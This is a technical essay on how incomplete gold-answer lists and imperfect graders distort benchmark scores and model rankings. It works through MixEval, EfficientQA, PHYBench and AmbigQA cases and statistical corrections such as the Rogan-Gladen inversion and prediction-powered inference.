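This explanation is plausible, but Ni and colleagues don't report how many differences each cause produced. The comparison also has no human labels, so a difference between the parsers doesn't show which was right. The leaderboard in their MixEval code repository uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade answers by default, but model graders make mistakes too, and some of the higher scores could come from accepting wrong answers.

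The free-form grading prompt handles some differences in wording well. One worked example asks how many more tokens a woman has than each of her siblings. It gives full marks to the response "3/8 million" because that equals the gold answer, 375000. A list of strings would be unlikely to include that form.

The prompt is less helpful for gaps and errors in the lists. It states that every gold answer is correct and that matching any of them is enough. Applied literally, this gives full marks to "Rights ethics" as an answer to which hand holds the torch. The prompt doesn't specify whether the list is complete, so GPT-3.5 has no instruction for grading a correct answer that is missing from it. GPT-3.5 also grades without the passage that came with the question, so for a DROP question the gold list is its main evidence.

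MixEval's *Guidelines for Custom Evaluation* include a response that is hard to grade in this way. The question asks what a manometer measures, the gold answers are "Manometric unit" and "Absolute Pressure", and the response is "A manometer measures pressure." The response scores 0 on exact match and 0.4 on token F1. A person would probably accept it, especially since many manometers measure pressure relative to the surrounding air rather than absolute pressure. But a strict grader that compares it with the gold answers could mark it down as too vague, as the prompt's own example does with "Christine" for the car in the film.

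### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

Ni and colleagues cite a test of MixEval's stability as evidence that the GPT-3.5 parser is stable. They made five versions of the benchmark by sampling different web questions and ran five models on each. The models averaged 77.64%, and the standard deviation of a model's score across versions averaged 0.36 points. The highest was 0.56 points, for Mistral-Small.

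About 85% of the distinct questions across any two versions appeared in only one of them, so each version shared about a quarter of its questions with the other. A low standard deviation is useful here because it means the makers can replace most of the questions without changing the scores much.

It doesn't show that the grading is correct, because all five versions use the same source datasets, gold lists and grader. Let T be the share of answers that are really correct in one version, and let L be the net loss from grading errors. The reported score is T − L. If L is about the same in every version, then

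SD(T − L) ≈ SD(T)

and the loss has almost no effect on the standard deviation. Scores of 77, 78 and 79 have the same spread as scores of 82, 83 and 84. A grader that marked every answer wrong would have a standard deviation of 0.

Low variation is also expected with a sample this large. A score near 78% on 4,000 independent questions has a standard error of about 0.65 points, and MixEval's versions share some questions, which makes their scores more alike. Exact-match scores would probably also vary little between versions, even though exact match rejects many correct answers.

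Ni and colleagues have stronger evidence that MixEval ranks models sensibly. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. MixEval-Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult questions, reached 0.96. Very uneven grading errors would have made such agreement unlikely. But a rank correlation doesn't change when all the models lose the same number of points, and these models ranged from 44% to 89% on MixEval, so errors of a few points would seldom have changed their order. The correlation is much weaker evidence that MixEval correctly ranks models with nearly equal scores.

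### How a split's share changes the total

MixEval's final score is the accuracy over all its questions, so each split counts in proportion to its size. If split s makes up a share wₛ of the questions and grading errors lower its score by Lₛ points, the total falls by

L = Σ wₛLₛ

Suppose false rejections lower a model's score by 5 points on TriviaQA and 15 points on DROP, and don't affect its scores on the other splits. These losses are hypothetical, but Ni and colleagues report the shares below.

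| Split | Loss on the split | Share of MixEval | Effect on MixEval | Share of MixEval-Hard | Effect on MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5 points | 31.2% | 1.56 points | 26.6% | 1.33 points |
| DROP | 15 points | 12.4% | 1.86 points | 16.7% | 2.51 points |
| Total | | | 3.42 points | | 3.84 points |

The total falls by 3.4 points on MixEval and by 3.8 on MixEval-Hard. The grader makes the same errors at the same rate on each split, and only the mixture differs. DROP makes up about an eighth of the questions on MixEval but causes more than half of the loss.

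The scores on the individual splits would be even more misleading. If the model really answered 88% of TriviaQA questions and 91% of DROP questions correctly, the reported scores would be 83% and 76%. A developer might then try to improve the model's reading and arithmetic, which DROP tests, even though the model was slightly better at those than at trivia.

Two equally accurate models could also lose different amounts because they word their answers differently. If one lost 5 points on DROP and the other 15, their MixEval totals would differ by 1.24 points. On the leaderboard that Ni and colleagues published in 2024, the top three models were within 0.9 points of one another.

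### Hard questions and faulty lists

The way Ni and colleagues chose the questions for MixEval-Hard could also concentrate grading errors there. They gave each question a difficulty score, which adds up the accuracies of all the models that got it wrong:

ξᵢ = Σ μⱼAᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is model j's accuracy on MixEval, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the grader marked model j's answer to question i wrong and 0 otherwise. A program then sampled questions with probability proportional to e^(λξᵢ), where λ sets how strongly it favours difficult ones. It also kept the range of topics similar to MixEval's.

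A question gets the highest difficulty score when even the best models fail it. A question with a faulty gold list can get the same score because the grader marks correct answers wrong. Suppose 80 of MixEval's 4,000 questions, or 2%, had faulty lists. If 60 of those were among the 1,000 questions in MixEval-Hard, they would make up 6% of that split.

Multiple-choice questions with a wrong key can get through in the same way. Ni and colleagues reproduce an MMLU question about how many men Elizabeth Taylor divorced. The key gives seven, but one of her seven husbands, Mike Todd, died during their marriage, so the usual reading gives six. Two of the models marked wrong had answered six. The researchers discuss this ambiguity and list the question among their examples of model errors.

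MixEval acknowledges that annotation errors affect its difficulty scores. It reports finding only a few such errors among models' wrong answers and judges the effect negligible, citing MixEval-Hard's high correlation with Chatbot Arena. The correlation is reasonable evidence about the ranking, but it can't show how many correct answers the grader rejected. So DROP's larger share of MixEval-Hard could mean that its questions are harder than average or that its gold lists omit more correct answers.

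### A deliberately uneven list in 2026

In most of these cases, the lists are uneven because of how people collected the answers, but in *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) the difference is deliberate. GroundBench tests models that can read images on how a robot should handle an object, such as pushing a button or pulling a door. Models normally pick an action from a fixed set of labels, but in a free-form version they describe the action in their own words. A program checks the description against a set of keywords for the correct action.

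The keyword set for "push" is looser than the others. Sattigeri kept it that way to match an earlier evaluation, which had disclosed the same bias. He recorded the difference in the file that defines the keywords. GroundBench's published results come from the version with fixed labels, so they don't show how much the looser keywords would change a score.

The effect on the total score would depend on how often "push" is the right action. If it were right for 40% of the questions, and the looser keywords raised the score on those by 10 points, the total would rise by 4 points. A model would then seem better at answering "push" questions than "pull" questions, and a test set with more buttons would produce higher scores than one with more doors.

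A longer keyword set for one action can be fair. People can describe a push as pressing, tapping or clicking, and if "pull" has fewer everyday synonyms, sets of equal length would reject more correct descriptions of pushing. To compare the actions fairly, the sets need to accept the same share of correct descriptions and equally few wrong ones. Checking this requires a sample of descriptions for each action that people have marked as right or wrong. Without such a sample, Sattigeri's disclosure at least gives users a reason to report the score for each action separately.

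## How wording and missing answers combine to shift scores and rankings

A gold list can cover more of one model's correct answers than another's, just as it can cover one split better than another. The grader then rejects more of the other model's correct answers, and the better model can rank below the worse one. Whether it does depends on quantities that one formula connects: the models' accuracy, the share of their correct answers that the list covers, and how well the grader handles differences in wording.

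### From true accuracy to observed score

Let p be a model's true accuracy, s the share of its correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. The observed score q is

q = ps + (1 − p)f

The term ps is the share of answers that are correct and get credit, and (1 − p)f is the share that are wrong but get credit. A perfect grader has s = 1 and f = 0, so q equals p. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same formula for language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They call s the grader's sensitivity and 1 − f its specificity, terms borrowed from medical testing.

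Wording and missing answers both act through s. Let c be coverage, m the share of covered answers that the grader recognises, and u the share of correct but uncovered answers that it accepts anyway. Then

s = cm + (1 − c)u

Exact match can't accept a correct answer that is missing from the list, so its u is 0 and s is c times m. If the list covers 80% of a model's correct answers (c) and the grader recognises 80% of those (m), only 64% get credit (s). A model grader can have a u above 0 if, for example, it recognises Jicheng as a former name for Beijing when the list omits it.

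Lee and colleagues also show that the observed score is too low when the true accuracy p is above f/(f + 1 − s) and too high when p is below it. In the sample that Feng and colleagues labelled, exact match had an s of 0.58 and an f of 0, so it would underrate any model that gets anything right. (These one-sided errors can also mislead researchers who use the grades to choose between ways of measuring a model's confidence.) The substring rule had an s of 0.83 and an f of 0.08, which puts the threshold at an accuracy of about 32%, so it would underrate a good model and overrate a very weak one. Both values of f are rough, because the sample's 26 wrong answers are too few to rule out a true rate of 10% even for exact match.

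### How the better model can come second

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A is right 70% of the time and model B 66%, but the gold lists cover 75% of A's correct answers and 90% of B's. The grader handles wording quite well (m = 0.95). It accepts no correct answers that are missing from the lists (u = 0) and accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 0.01). These numbers are invented, and the counts below are rounded.

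| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 660 |
| Rejected because the list lacks them | 175 | 66 |
| Rejected because of their wording | 26 | 30 |
| Correct answers accepted | 499 | 564 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3 | 3 |
| Observed score | 50.2% | 56.8% |

In terms of the formula, s is 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.7125 for model A and 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 for model B, so

q for A = 0.70 × 0.7125 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.502

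q for B = 0.66 × 0.855 + 0.34 × 0.01 = 0.568

Model A is four points better and scores 6.6 points worse.

A grader that recognised every rewording (m = 1) would raise the scores to 52.8% for model A and 59.7% for model B, but it would slightly widen B's lead, because B has more covered answers and so gains more from better matching. Better coverage of A's answers would restore the correct order. The two models tie when the lists cover about 85% of A's correct answers, so a five-point difference in coverage is enough to hide a four-point difference in accuracy.

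Wording alone could cause the same reversal. Suppose the lists covered 90% of both models' correct answers, but model A wrote long sentences and the grader recognised only 80% of its correct answers that were on the lists. A would then score 50.7%. The scores would be almost the same as before, but correcting them would require a better way to match answers to the lists rather than longer lists.

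The gap between two observed scores breaks down exactly into a part due to accuracy and a part due to the grader:

q_A − q_B = (s̄ − f)(p_A − p_B) + p̄(s_A − s_B)

Here s̄ and p̄ are the averages over the two models, and f is the same for both. In the coverage example, A's higher accuracy adds 3.1 points to the difference in scores and its lower acceptance rate subtracts 9.7, so A scores 6.6 points lower than the other model.

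### When the order survives

If the grader accepts the same share of both models' correct answers, the second part of the gap is zero, so the gap shrinks but keeps its sign. If that share, s, were 0.7125, A's four-point lead would shrink to 2.85 points.

A letter key comes close to this case because s is near 1 for every model whose letter the grader can read. Suppose a program reads 99% of the right letters from both models and never accepts a wrong one. If A picks the right option 70% of the time and B 66%, including lucky guesses, they score 69.3% and 65.3%. The questions themselves can still distort the ranking. *BenchMarker* (2026) ranked ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks before and after removing questions with predicted writing errors, such as unclear wording. Models moved by up to two places, more than they did when the researchers removed questions at random.

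In image recognition, missing labels can lower scores substantially while barely changing the ranking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) added accepted answers to the original labels for a sample of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs. The best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90, so about one pair of models in twenty changed order. These models name classes instead of writing sentences, so a missing label probably lowers their scores by similar amounts. With free-form answers, s can differ more from model to model.

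Asking more questions doesn't help if s differs. The next table repeats the coverage example with tests of different sizes, treating the two models' scores as independent.

| Questions | Standard error of A's score | Standard error of the gap | Chance that B comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.0 points | 83% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | Over 99.9% |

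Model A's score is 19.8 points too low on average in all three rows, and model B's is 9.2 points too low. Adding questions reduces the random error but not this bias, so the larger test ranks the models wrongly more often. An error bar that reflects only the number of questions would make model B's lead look convincing.

### A reversal in the EfficientQA competition

The same thing happened in EfficientQA, a competition at the 2020 machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Teams had to build question-answering systems that fit within strict storage limits, and the organisers had three people rate the answers of eight systems.

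The raters judged each answer separately. They worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and decided whether it was ambiguous. They then marked the answer "definitely correct", "possibly correct" or "definitely incorrect". "Possibly correct" covered answers that were right under some reading of the question or at some point in time. In the human scores below, an answer counts as correct only if at least two raters marked it "definitely correct". Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct.

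The last column below is the exact-match score divided by the human score. This equals s, the acceptance rate, if exact match accepted no wrong answers.

| System | Exact match | Human rating | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | 54.00% | 65.80% | 0.82 |
| FB Hybrid | 53.89% | 67.38% | 0.80 |
| FB system | 53.33% | 65.18% | 0.82 |
| Ousia-Tohoku Soseki | 50.17% | 62.01% | 0.81 |
| BUT R2-D2 | 47.28% | 58.96% | 0.80 |
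| UCLNLP-FB | 33.44% | 39.40% | 0.85 |
| NAVER RDR | 32.06% | 42.23% | 0.76 |
| UCLNLP-FB (29M) | 26.78% | 32.45% | 0.83 |

In the track for systems under 500 megabytes, UCLNLP-FB beat NAVER RDR by 1.4 points on exact match but trailed it by 2.8 points with human raters. By the breakdown above, NAVER RDR's higher accuracy added about 2.3 points to its exact-match score relative to UCLNLP-FB's, and its lower acceptance rate subtracted about 3.7.

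The two systems found answers differently, which may explain why their acceptance rates differed. UCLNLP-FB looked up the most similar question in a stored collection of questions and answers and returned that question's answer. The collection included the gold answers from Natural Questions, the dataset the competition was modelled on, so many of its answers probably had the length and style of a gold answer. NAVER RDR copied its answers from Wikipedia passages, where the right phrase may start or end a word away from the one an annotator chose.

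The implied rates depend on the assumption about wrong answers, but they depend more on how strict the raters were. If exact match had accepted 2% of wrong answers, the rates would be 0.82 and 0.73, and the gap between them would be about the same. Counting "possibly correct" answers as correct raises the two systems' scores to 47.4% and 55.0% and lowers the implied rates to 0.71 and 0.58.

MS UnitedQA and FB Hybrid also changed places, but the other 26 of the 28 pairs kept their order. Six of the eight implied rates are between 0.80 and 0.83, and differences that small can reverse the order only of systems with similar scores. Min and colleagues similarly warn that human rating may change the order of systems within about one point of each other on exact match. The gap in the 500-megabyte result is also fairly small for judging which system would do better on new questions. Even on a test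 of 2,000 questions, the difference between two scores near 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Ambiguous questions could have contributed to the reversal, since raters can accept several readings of a question when the gold list has only one. The organisers checked the human ranking on a stricter set, keeping a question only if at least three of the original annotators had found a short answer and none of the three raters had called it ambiguous. This left 51.5% of the questions. Min and colleagues report that the overall ranking did not change. That is true within every track, although FB system overtook MS UnitedQA, which was in a different track. NAVER RDR's lead over UCLNLP-FB grew from 2.8 to 7.7 points, so it didn't win the human rating by offering answers that were right only under an unusual reading. The organisers don't give exact-match scores for this set, so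 it is unclear whether the reversal would have occurred there too.

### The same problem with 2026 models

Unequal grading also affects current models, not just the competition's older systems, which wrote short answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check how six physics benchmarks graded three frontier models. PHYBench's rule-based grader measures how far a model's formula is from the reference formula. It gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer had the same quantity in a different form, √6P/18.

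The physicists examined the 56 PHYBench questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol in a separate run. They attributed 40 of the failures to the grader, 13 to a faulty question or reference answer, and 3 to the model. The researchers then dropped the 13 faulty questions from their sample of 100 and re-scored the models with a language-model grader.

| Model | Original PHYBench score | Corrected score |
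|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first, and the spread shrank from 20 points to less than three. The top two models also swapped places on UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems. On the other four benchmarks, the order of the three models stayed the same even though scores rose by up to 82 points.

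GPT-5.6-Sol's new lead of 0.3 points is weak evidence that it is the better model, because the physicists reviewed only questions that it had failed. A faulty question on which only Gemini or Claude was marked wrong would have stayed in the test. But removing 13 questions could not by itself close a 20-point gap, so most of the difference between the original scores must have come from how the grader handled each model's formulas.

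### How much is wording and how much is missing

Comparing exact match with human rating gives s but doesn't separate c from m. To separate them, someone has to read and sort the rejected answers. *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (Shao and Huang, 2021) did this on a small scale for AmbigQA, the task in which a system tries to find every valid answer to a question.

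The scoring marked 1,323 of their system's answers in the development set as wrong. Of 25 drawn at random, 13 (52%) reworded a gold answer, 7 (28%) were correct but missing from the gold list, and 5 (20%) were wrong. So four out of five sampled answers marked wrong were right, and about two-thirds of those were rejected because of their wording.

The system also produced 2,046 answers that did match the lists. Applying the sample's percentages to all 1,323 rejected answers gives a rough estimate of c, m and s:

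| Kind of answer | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| On the gold list | 2,046 |
| Reworded gold answer | 688 |
| Correct but unlisted | 370 |
| Wrong | 265 |

The lists cover 2,734 of the 3,104 correct answers, so c is 0.88. The grader recognised 2,046 of those 2,734, so m is 0.75. Multiplying c by m gives an s of 0.66, which would rise to 0.88 if the grader recognised every rewording. By this estimate, 92% of the system's answers were correct, but the grader, using the gold lists, marked only 61% correct.

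The estimate is imprecise because the sample has only 25 answers. If missing answers caused 7 of 20 false rejections, a 95% interval for their true share runs from 15% to 59%. AmbigQA's annotators tried to write down every valid answer and recorded an average of 2.2 per question, but by this estimate they still missed about one in eight of the correct answers that this system gave. Datasets whose makers wanted only one good answer per question probably miss more. In Kamalloo and colleagues' larger sample from NQ-open, wording also caused more false rejections than missing answers did.

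### Working back from the score to the accuracy

If researchers know s and f, they can solve the formula for p:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For model A, this gives (0.502 − 0.01) / (0.7125 − 0.01) = 0.70, its true accuracy. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss cases and give false alarms. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders, and it works for exact match too.

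In practice, nobody knows s and f. Researchers have to estimate them by having people label a sample of answers, and errors in those estimates carry over into p. If the test has n questions and the sample has n₁ correct and n₀ wrong answers, the squared standard error of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ] / (s − f)²

Suppose model A answers 1,000 questions and people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from elsewhere in the same benchmark. The three terms in the square brackets are then 0.000250, 0.001004 and 0.000009. Dividing their sum by 0.7025² gives 0.00256, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.051, or about 5 points. Model A's corrected accuracy is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 80%, and model B's 66% is well inside that interval.

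About four-fifths of the squared error comes from s. A larger test therefore improves the estimate much less than a larger labelled sample does:

| Questions | Labelled correct answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.1 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 400 | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the labels between correct and wrong answers according to the grader's error rates. Their rule would give model A about 18 labelled wrong answers for every 100 correct ones, because exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer.

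### Is the correction worth it?

The labelers could also estimate the accuracy directly. To find 100 correct answers by model A, they would have to label about 143 answers drawn at random. The share of those 143 that are correct estimates A's accuracy with a standard error of 3.8 points. The correction has a larger standard error, 5.1 points, even though it uses the same labels plus 1,000 graded answers.

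Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone. A grader that is equally reliable on right and wrong answers has to be right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited graded answers. With an s of 0.95, the correction for model A would have a standard error of 2.3 points and would easily beat the 143 labels alone. The correction therefore helps least when the grader is least reliable. On Chatbot Arena votes, where the grader has to predict which of two responses a person preferred, none of the seven language models that Lee and colleagues tested was reliable enough.

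Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) places it among the methods that don't model the grader's error rates at all. Researchers measure how far the grader's average is from the human average on the labelled sample, then shift the full test score by that amount:

corrected score = grader's score on the unlabelled answers + (human average − grader's average on the labelled answers)

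Suppose people accept 100 of model A's 143 labelled answers (69.9%) and the grader accepts 71 (49.7%). The grader's score is then 20.3 points too low. Adding 20.3 points to the grader's score of 50.2% on the other 1,000 answers gives a corrected score of 70.5%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large samples this method is always more precise than inverting the formula, unless the grader is perfect. They also recommend a tuned version called PPI++. It starts from the human average and adds only a fraction λ of the difference between the grader's scores on the unlabelled and labelled answers. With λ = 0 it ignores the grader, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. For model A the best λ is about 0.5. Their formulas give the following standard errors for 143 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled answers:

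| Method | Standard error for model A |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.8 points |
| Inverting the formula | 5.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.7 points |
| Tuned version | 3.1 points |

Exact match allows a simpler design, because nearly every answer it accepts is correct. If people label 143 of model A's rejected answers instead of a random sample of all its answers, they will find about 40% correct. Adding 40% of the rejected 49.8% to the observed 50.2% gives an accuracy of about 70%, with a standard error of 2.3 points. Counting every accepted answer as correct makes this estimate 0.3 points too high, so people should also check a few accepted answers.

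A weak grader adds little information, whichever formula researchers use. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used labels for a tenth of the votes, about 41 to 49, and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the grader. Both graders predicted the votes poorly. The 90% intervals averaged 76–96 points wide for the inverted formula, 35–44 for prediction-powered inference and 27–30 for the tuned version, while the ordinary interval from the labelled votes alone is only about 24–26 points wide. Reporting the graders' raw scores would have been worse, since in three of the six comparisons the resulting intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data.

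Lee and colleagues point out that inverting the formula still has one advantage, which is that only s and f must be the same in the labelled sample and the test. Prediction-powered inference also requires the accuracy to be the same. Suppose people label model A's answers to easier questions, of which it gets 90% right. The grader's score on those questions is 25.8 points too low, because there are more correct answers for it to reject. Prediction-powered inference would add 25.8 points to the grader's score of 50.2% on the real test and put A's accuracy at 76%, six points too high, whereas the inverted formula would still give 70%. Drawing the labelled answers at random from the test avoids the problem.

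Random sampling isn't always possible either. On sites where people vote between pairs of models, the organisers may choose the next pair based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings built from such votes.

### Each model and split needs its own acceptance rate

Labelling is expensive, so it is tempting to estimate s and f once and use them for every model. This can't repair a reversed ranking. If both models share the same s and f, the corrected gap is

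p_A − p_B = (q_A − q_B) / (s − f)

Dividing by s − f widens the gap without changing its direction, as long as s is larger than f. If we use model B's s of 0.855 for both models, the corrected accuracy is 58.2% for model A and 66% for model B, so B's false lead grows from 6.6 to 7.8 points.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this error in real data. Fiedler gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and removed the final answer letter from their responses. A language-model grader without an answer key then judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The removed letters showed which responses were right, so Fiedler could measure the grader's mistakes without human labels.

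On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. But the grader Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses and only 75% of Gemma's. It also accepted more than 60% of both models' wrong responses. The estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen were as follows:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inverted formula, Qwen's rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
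| Inverted formula, each model's own rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared rates made a wrong result much worse, with an interval that excluded the truth by a wide margin. Separate rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to use, because the formula divides by s − f, which was only about 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. The grading task in this test was unusually hard, since graders normally see a final answer and a key. An exact-match grader would have an f close to zero and wouldn't produce such extreme intervals, but its s can also differ between models, as it did in EfficientQA.

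Correcting with shared rates can still mislead when the two models' rates look similar. On the mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference between the models in s − f, and their true accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. With Mistral Large as the grader, the correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero. When two models are nearly tied, even a small difference in how the grader treats them decides the result.

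Splits need separate rates for the same reason. Suppose model A is right on 70% of the questions in each of two equally large splits, trivia and reading comprehension, and s is 0.85 on trivia and 0.575 on reading. The average s is 0.7125, so correcting with this pooled rate gives the right total. But correcting each split with the pooled rate gives 84% for trivia and 56% for reading, even though the model is equally accurate on both. If all the labelled answers come from the trivia split, the corrected total is also wrong, at 59%.

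Fiedler advises publishing each model's estimates of s and f with their intervals, the number of labels, and whether models share them. If s − f is small or differs clearly between models, researchers should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the formula that gives the most attractive result. Following this advice for every model and split takes a lot of labelling. With 20 models and five splits, getting 100 labelled correct answers for each combination would require 10,000 in total, and each resulting accuracy could still have a standard error of several points.

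## What a language model gains by matching answers to the gold list

Correcting a score with human labels takes the most work when the grader rejects many correct answers. In the samples from NQ-open and AmbigQA, differences in wording caused more of those rejections than answers missing from the gold list did, so a grader that recognised rewordings would leave much less to correct. Answer matching uses a language model, called the matcher, to recognise rewordings.

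Chandak and colleagues publish the prompt they used. Grading one answer takes three steps:

1. The tested model receives the question without options and writes a response. Models that reason at length put their final answer between two tags, and only that part goes to the matcher.
2. A program puts the question, the gold answer and the response into the matcher's prompt.
3. The matcher reasons step by step and ends with "1" for a match or "0" for no match.

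The prompt tells the matcher to compare the two answers and not to assess whether the response is correct. A response matches if it has at least as much information as the gold answer, in any wording. It may be more specific, as "Labrador" is more specific than "dog", and it may include additional correct answers. For numbers, the prompt sets a tolerance:

|response − gold answer| / mean(response, gold answer) < 1%

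If the gold answer is 3.14, a response of 3.16 matches because it is 0.6% off, but 3.2 doesn't because it is 1.9% off. The same rule would accept 1959 when the gold answer is 1960. A capable model would probably not treat a year as a measurement, but the prompt makes no exception for dates.

Under the rule about information, an answer can add detail to the gold answer but can't leave any out. If the gold answer to the flag question is "1960", the matcher should accept both "July 4, 1960" and the incorrect "July 5, 1960", because it doesn't have to check the extra detail. If the gold answer is "July 4, 1960", it should reject "1960", which Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators counted as correct. Whether the matcher should accept a vague answer therefore depends on how precise the gold answer is.

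### Grading without the gold answer

A model can also grade without a gold answer, using only the question, the response and what it learned in training. To grade "Peking" this way, it must have learned that Beijing used to be called that, whereas a model with a gold list only has to match "Pekin" to another spelling on the list.

Checking an answer can be almost as hard as producing one. Chandak and colleagues showed Qwen models the options of a multiple-choice question one at a time and asked whether each was correct. A model passed only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. On MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the models passed about as often as they answered the same questions correctly without options, though the smaller models did worse at checking than at answering.

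Some tasks are easier to grade without a gold answer. Suppose a question asks for any network in which the shortest route between two points has three steps. A program can measure the route in the model's network directly. A matcher would need a list of all the valid networks and would have to check whether the model's network has the same structure as one of them.

### Earlier matchers

Researchers trained smaller models for this comparison before general-purpose language models were good enough. BEM, from 2022, is a version of Google's language model BERT trained to read a question, a gold answer and a candidate answer and decide whether the two answers are equivalent. Its training examples came from SQuAD, and it did poorly on a different kind of question, about cause and effect. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,688 answers to such questions in *CFMatch*, and BEM's verdicts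 differed from their labels on 702. Token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 differed on only 51. BEM often accepted opposites or closely related words, such as "less" for "more" and "Thursday" for "Wednesday", probably because such words appear in similar contexts.

Li and colleagues built a matcher, later renamed PEDANTS, using rules adapted from quiz competitions, where judges decide which answers to accept. Under one rule, "Europe" is wrong as the location of the Eiffel Tower if the gold answer is "France". They had GPT-4 write 4,234 examples that followed the rules, then used them to train a simple classifier of less than one megabyte, which works alongside token F1. On a test set judged by quiz experts, it agreed with the experts more often than a BERT model trained on the same examples did. The rules also require accepting a correct answer that is missing from the gold list, but a classifier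 that small can hardly store the facts needed to recognise one.

In 2024, general-purpose language models still varied in how well they matched answers to a gold list. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had eleven language models and two string rules grade answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. They gave the language models the gold answers. Only GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama came close to human graders, and their scores could still differ from the human score by up to 5 points. Some of the weaker models accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as correct answers.

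### Measuring agreement with Scott's pi

The simplest measure of a grader is the share of its verdicts that agree with human verdicts, but this can make a useless grader look good. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 70% of the time. Scott's pi subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. To get Pₑ, let r be the average of the shares of answers that the two graders accept. If both accepted answers at random at this rate, they would agree with probability

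Pₑ = r² + (1 − r)²

For the grader that accepts everything, r is the average of 0.70 and 1.00, or 0.85. Pₑ is then 0.745, and π is (0.70 − 0.745) / 0.255 = −0.18, which is worse than chance. A grader that accepts 65 of the 70 correct answers and 5 of the 30 wrong ones agrees with people on 90 answers. It accepts 70 in total, so r is 0.70, Pₑ is 0.58 and π is 0.76.

Cohen's kappa, which Molfese and colleagues used for letter extraction, makes a similar correction but uses each grader's own acceptance rate. A grader that accepts every answer gets a kappa of 0. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi because, for the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when a grader's acceptance rate is very different from that of human graders.

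In Thakur and colleagues' study, Llama 3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. A grader could agree with people more than 90% of the time and still give a model a score over 10 points away from the human one.

### The 2025 agreement study

Chandak and colleagues first tested matchers on the hardest level of MATH, where Math-Verify's symbolic rules could determine which answers were correct. The tested model was Qwen2.5-7B. The questions also have a multiple-choice version, so the researchers could compare the formats on the same questions.

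| Method | Scott's pi with rule-based verdicts |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 without the gold answer | 0.72 |
| Each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

With about half the answers correct, a pi of 0.97 means about 1.5% of the verdicts differ, and a pi of 0.72 means about 14%. Access to the gold answer made much more difference than model size. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, almost 400 times as many as the smallest matcher, but without the gold answer it was a far worse grader.

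An average score can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B judged each option separately, its score was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But a pi of 0.43 at that level means the two methods disagreed on more than a quarter of the questions. Their errors happened to cancel out for this model but might not for another.

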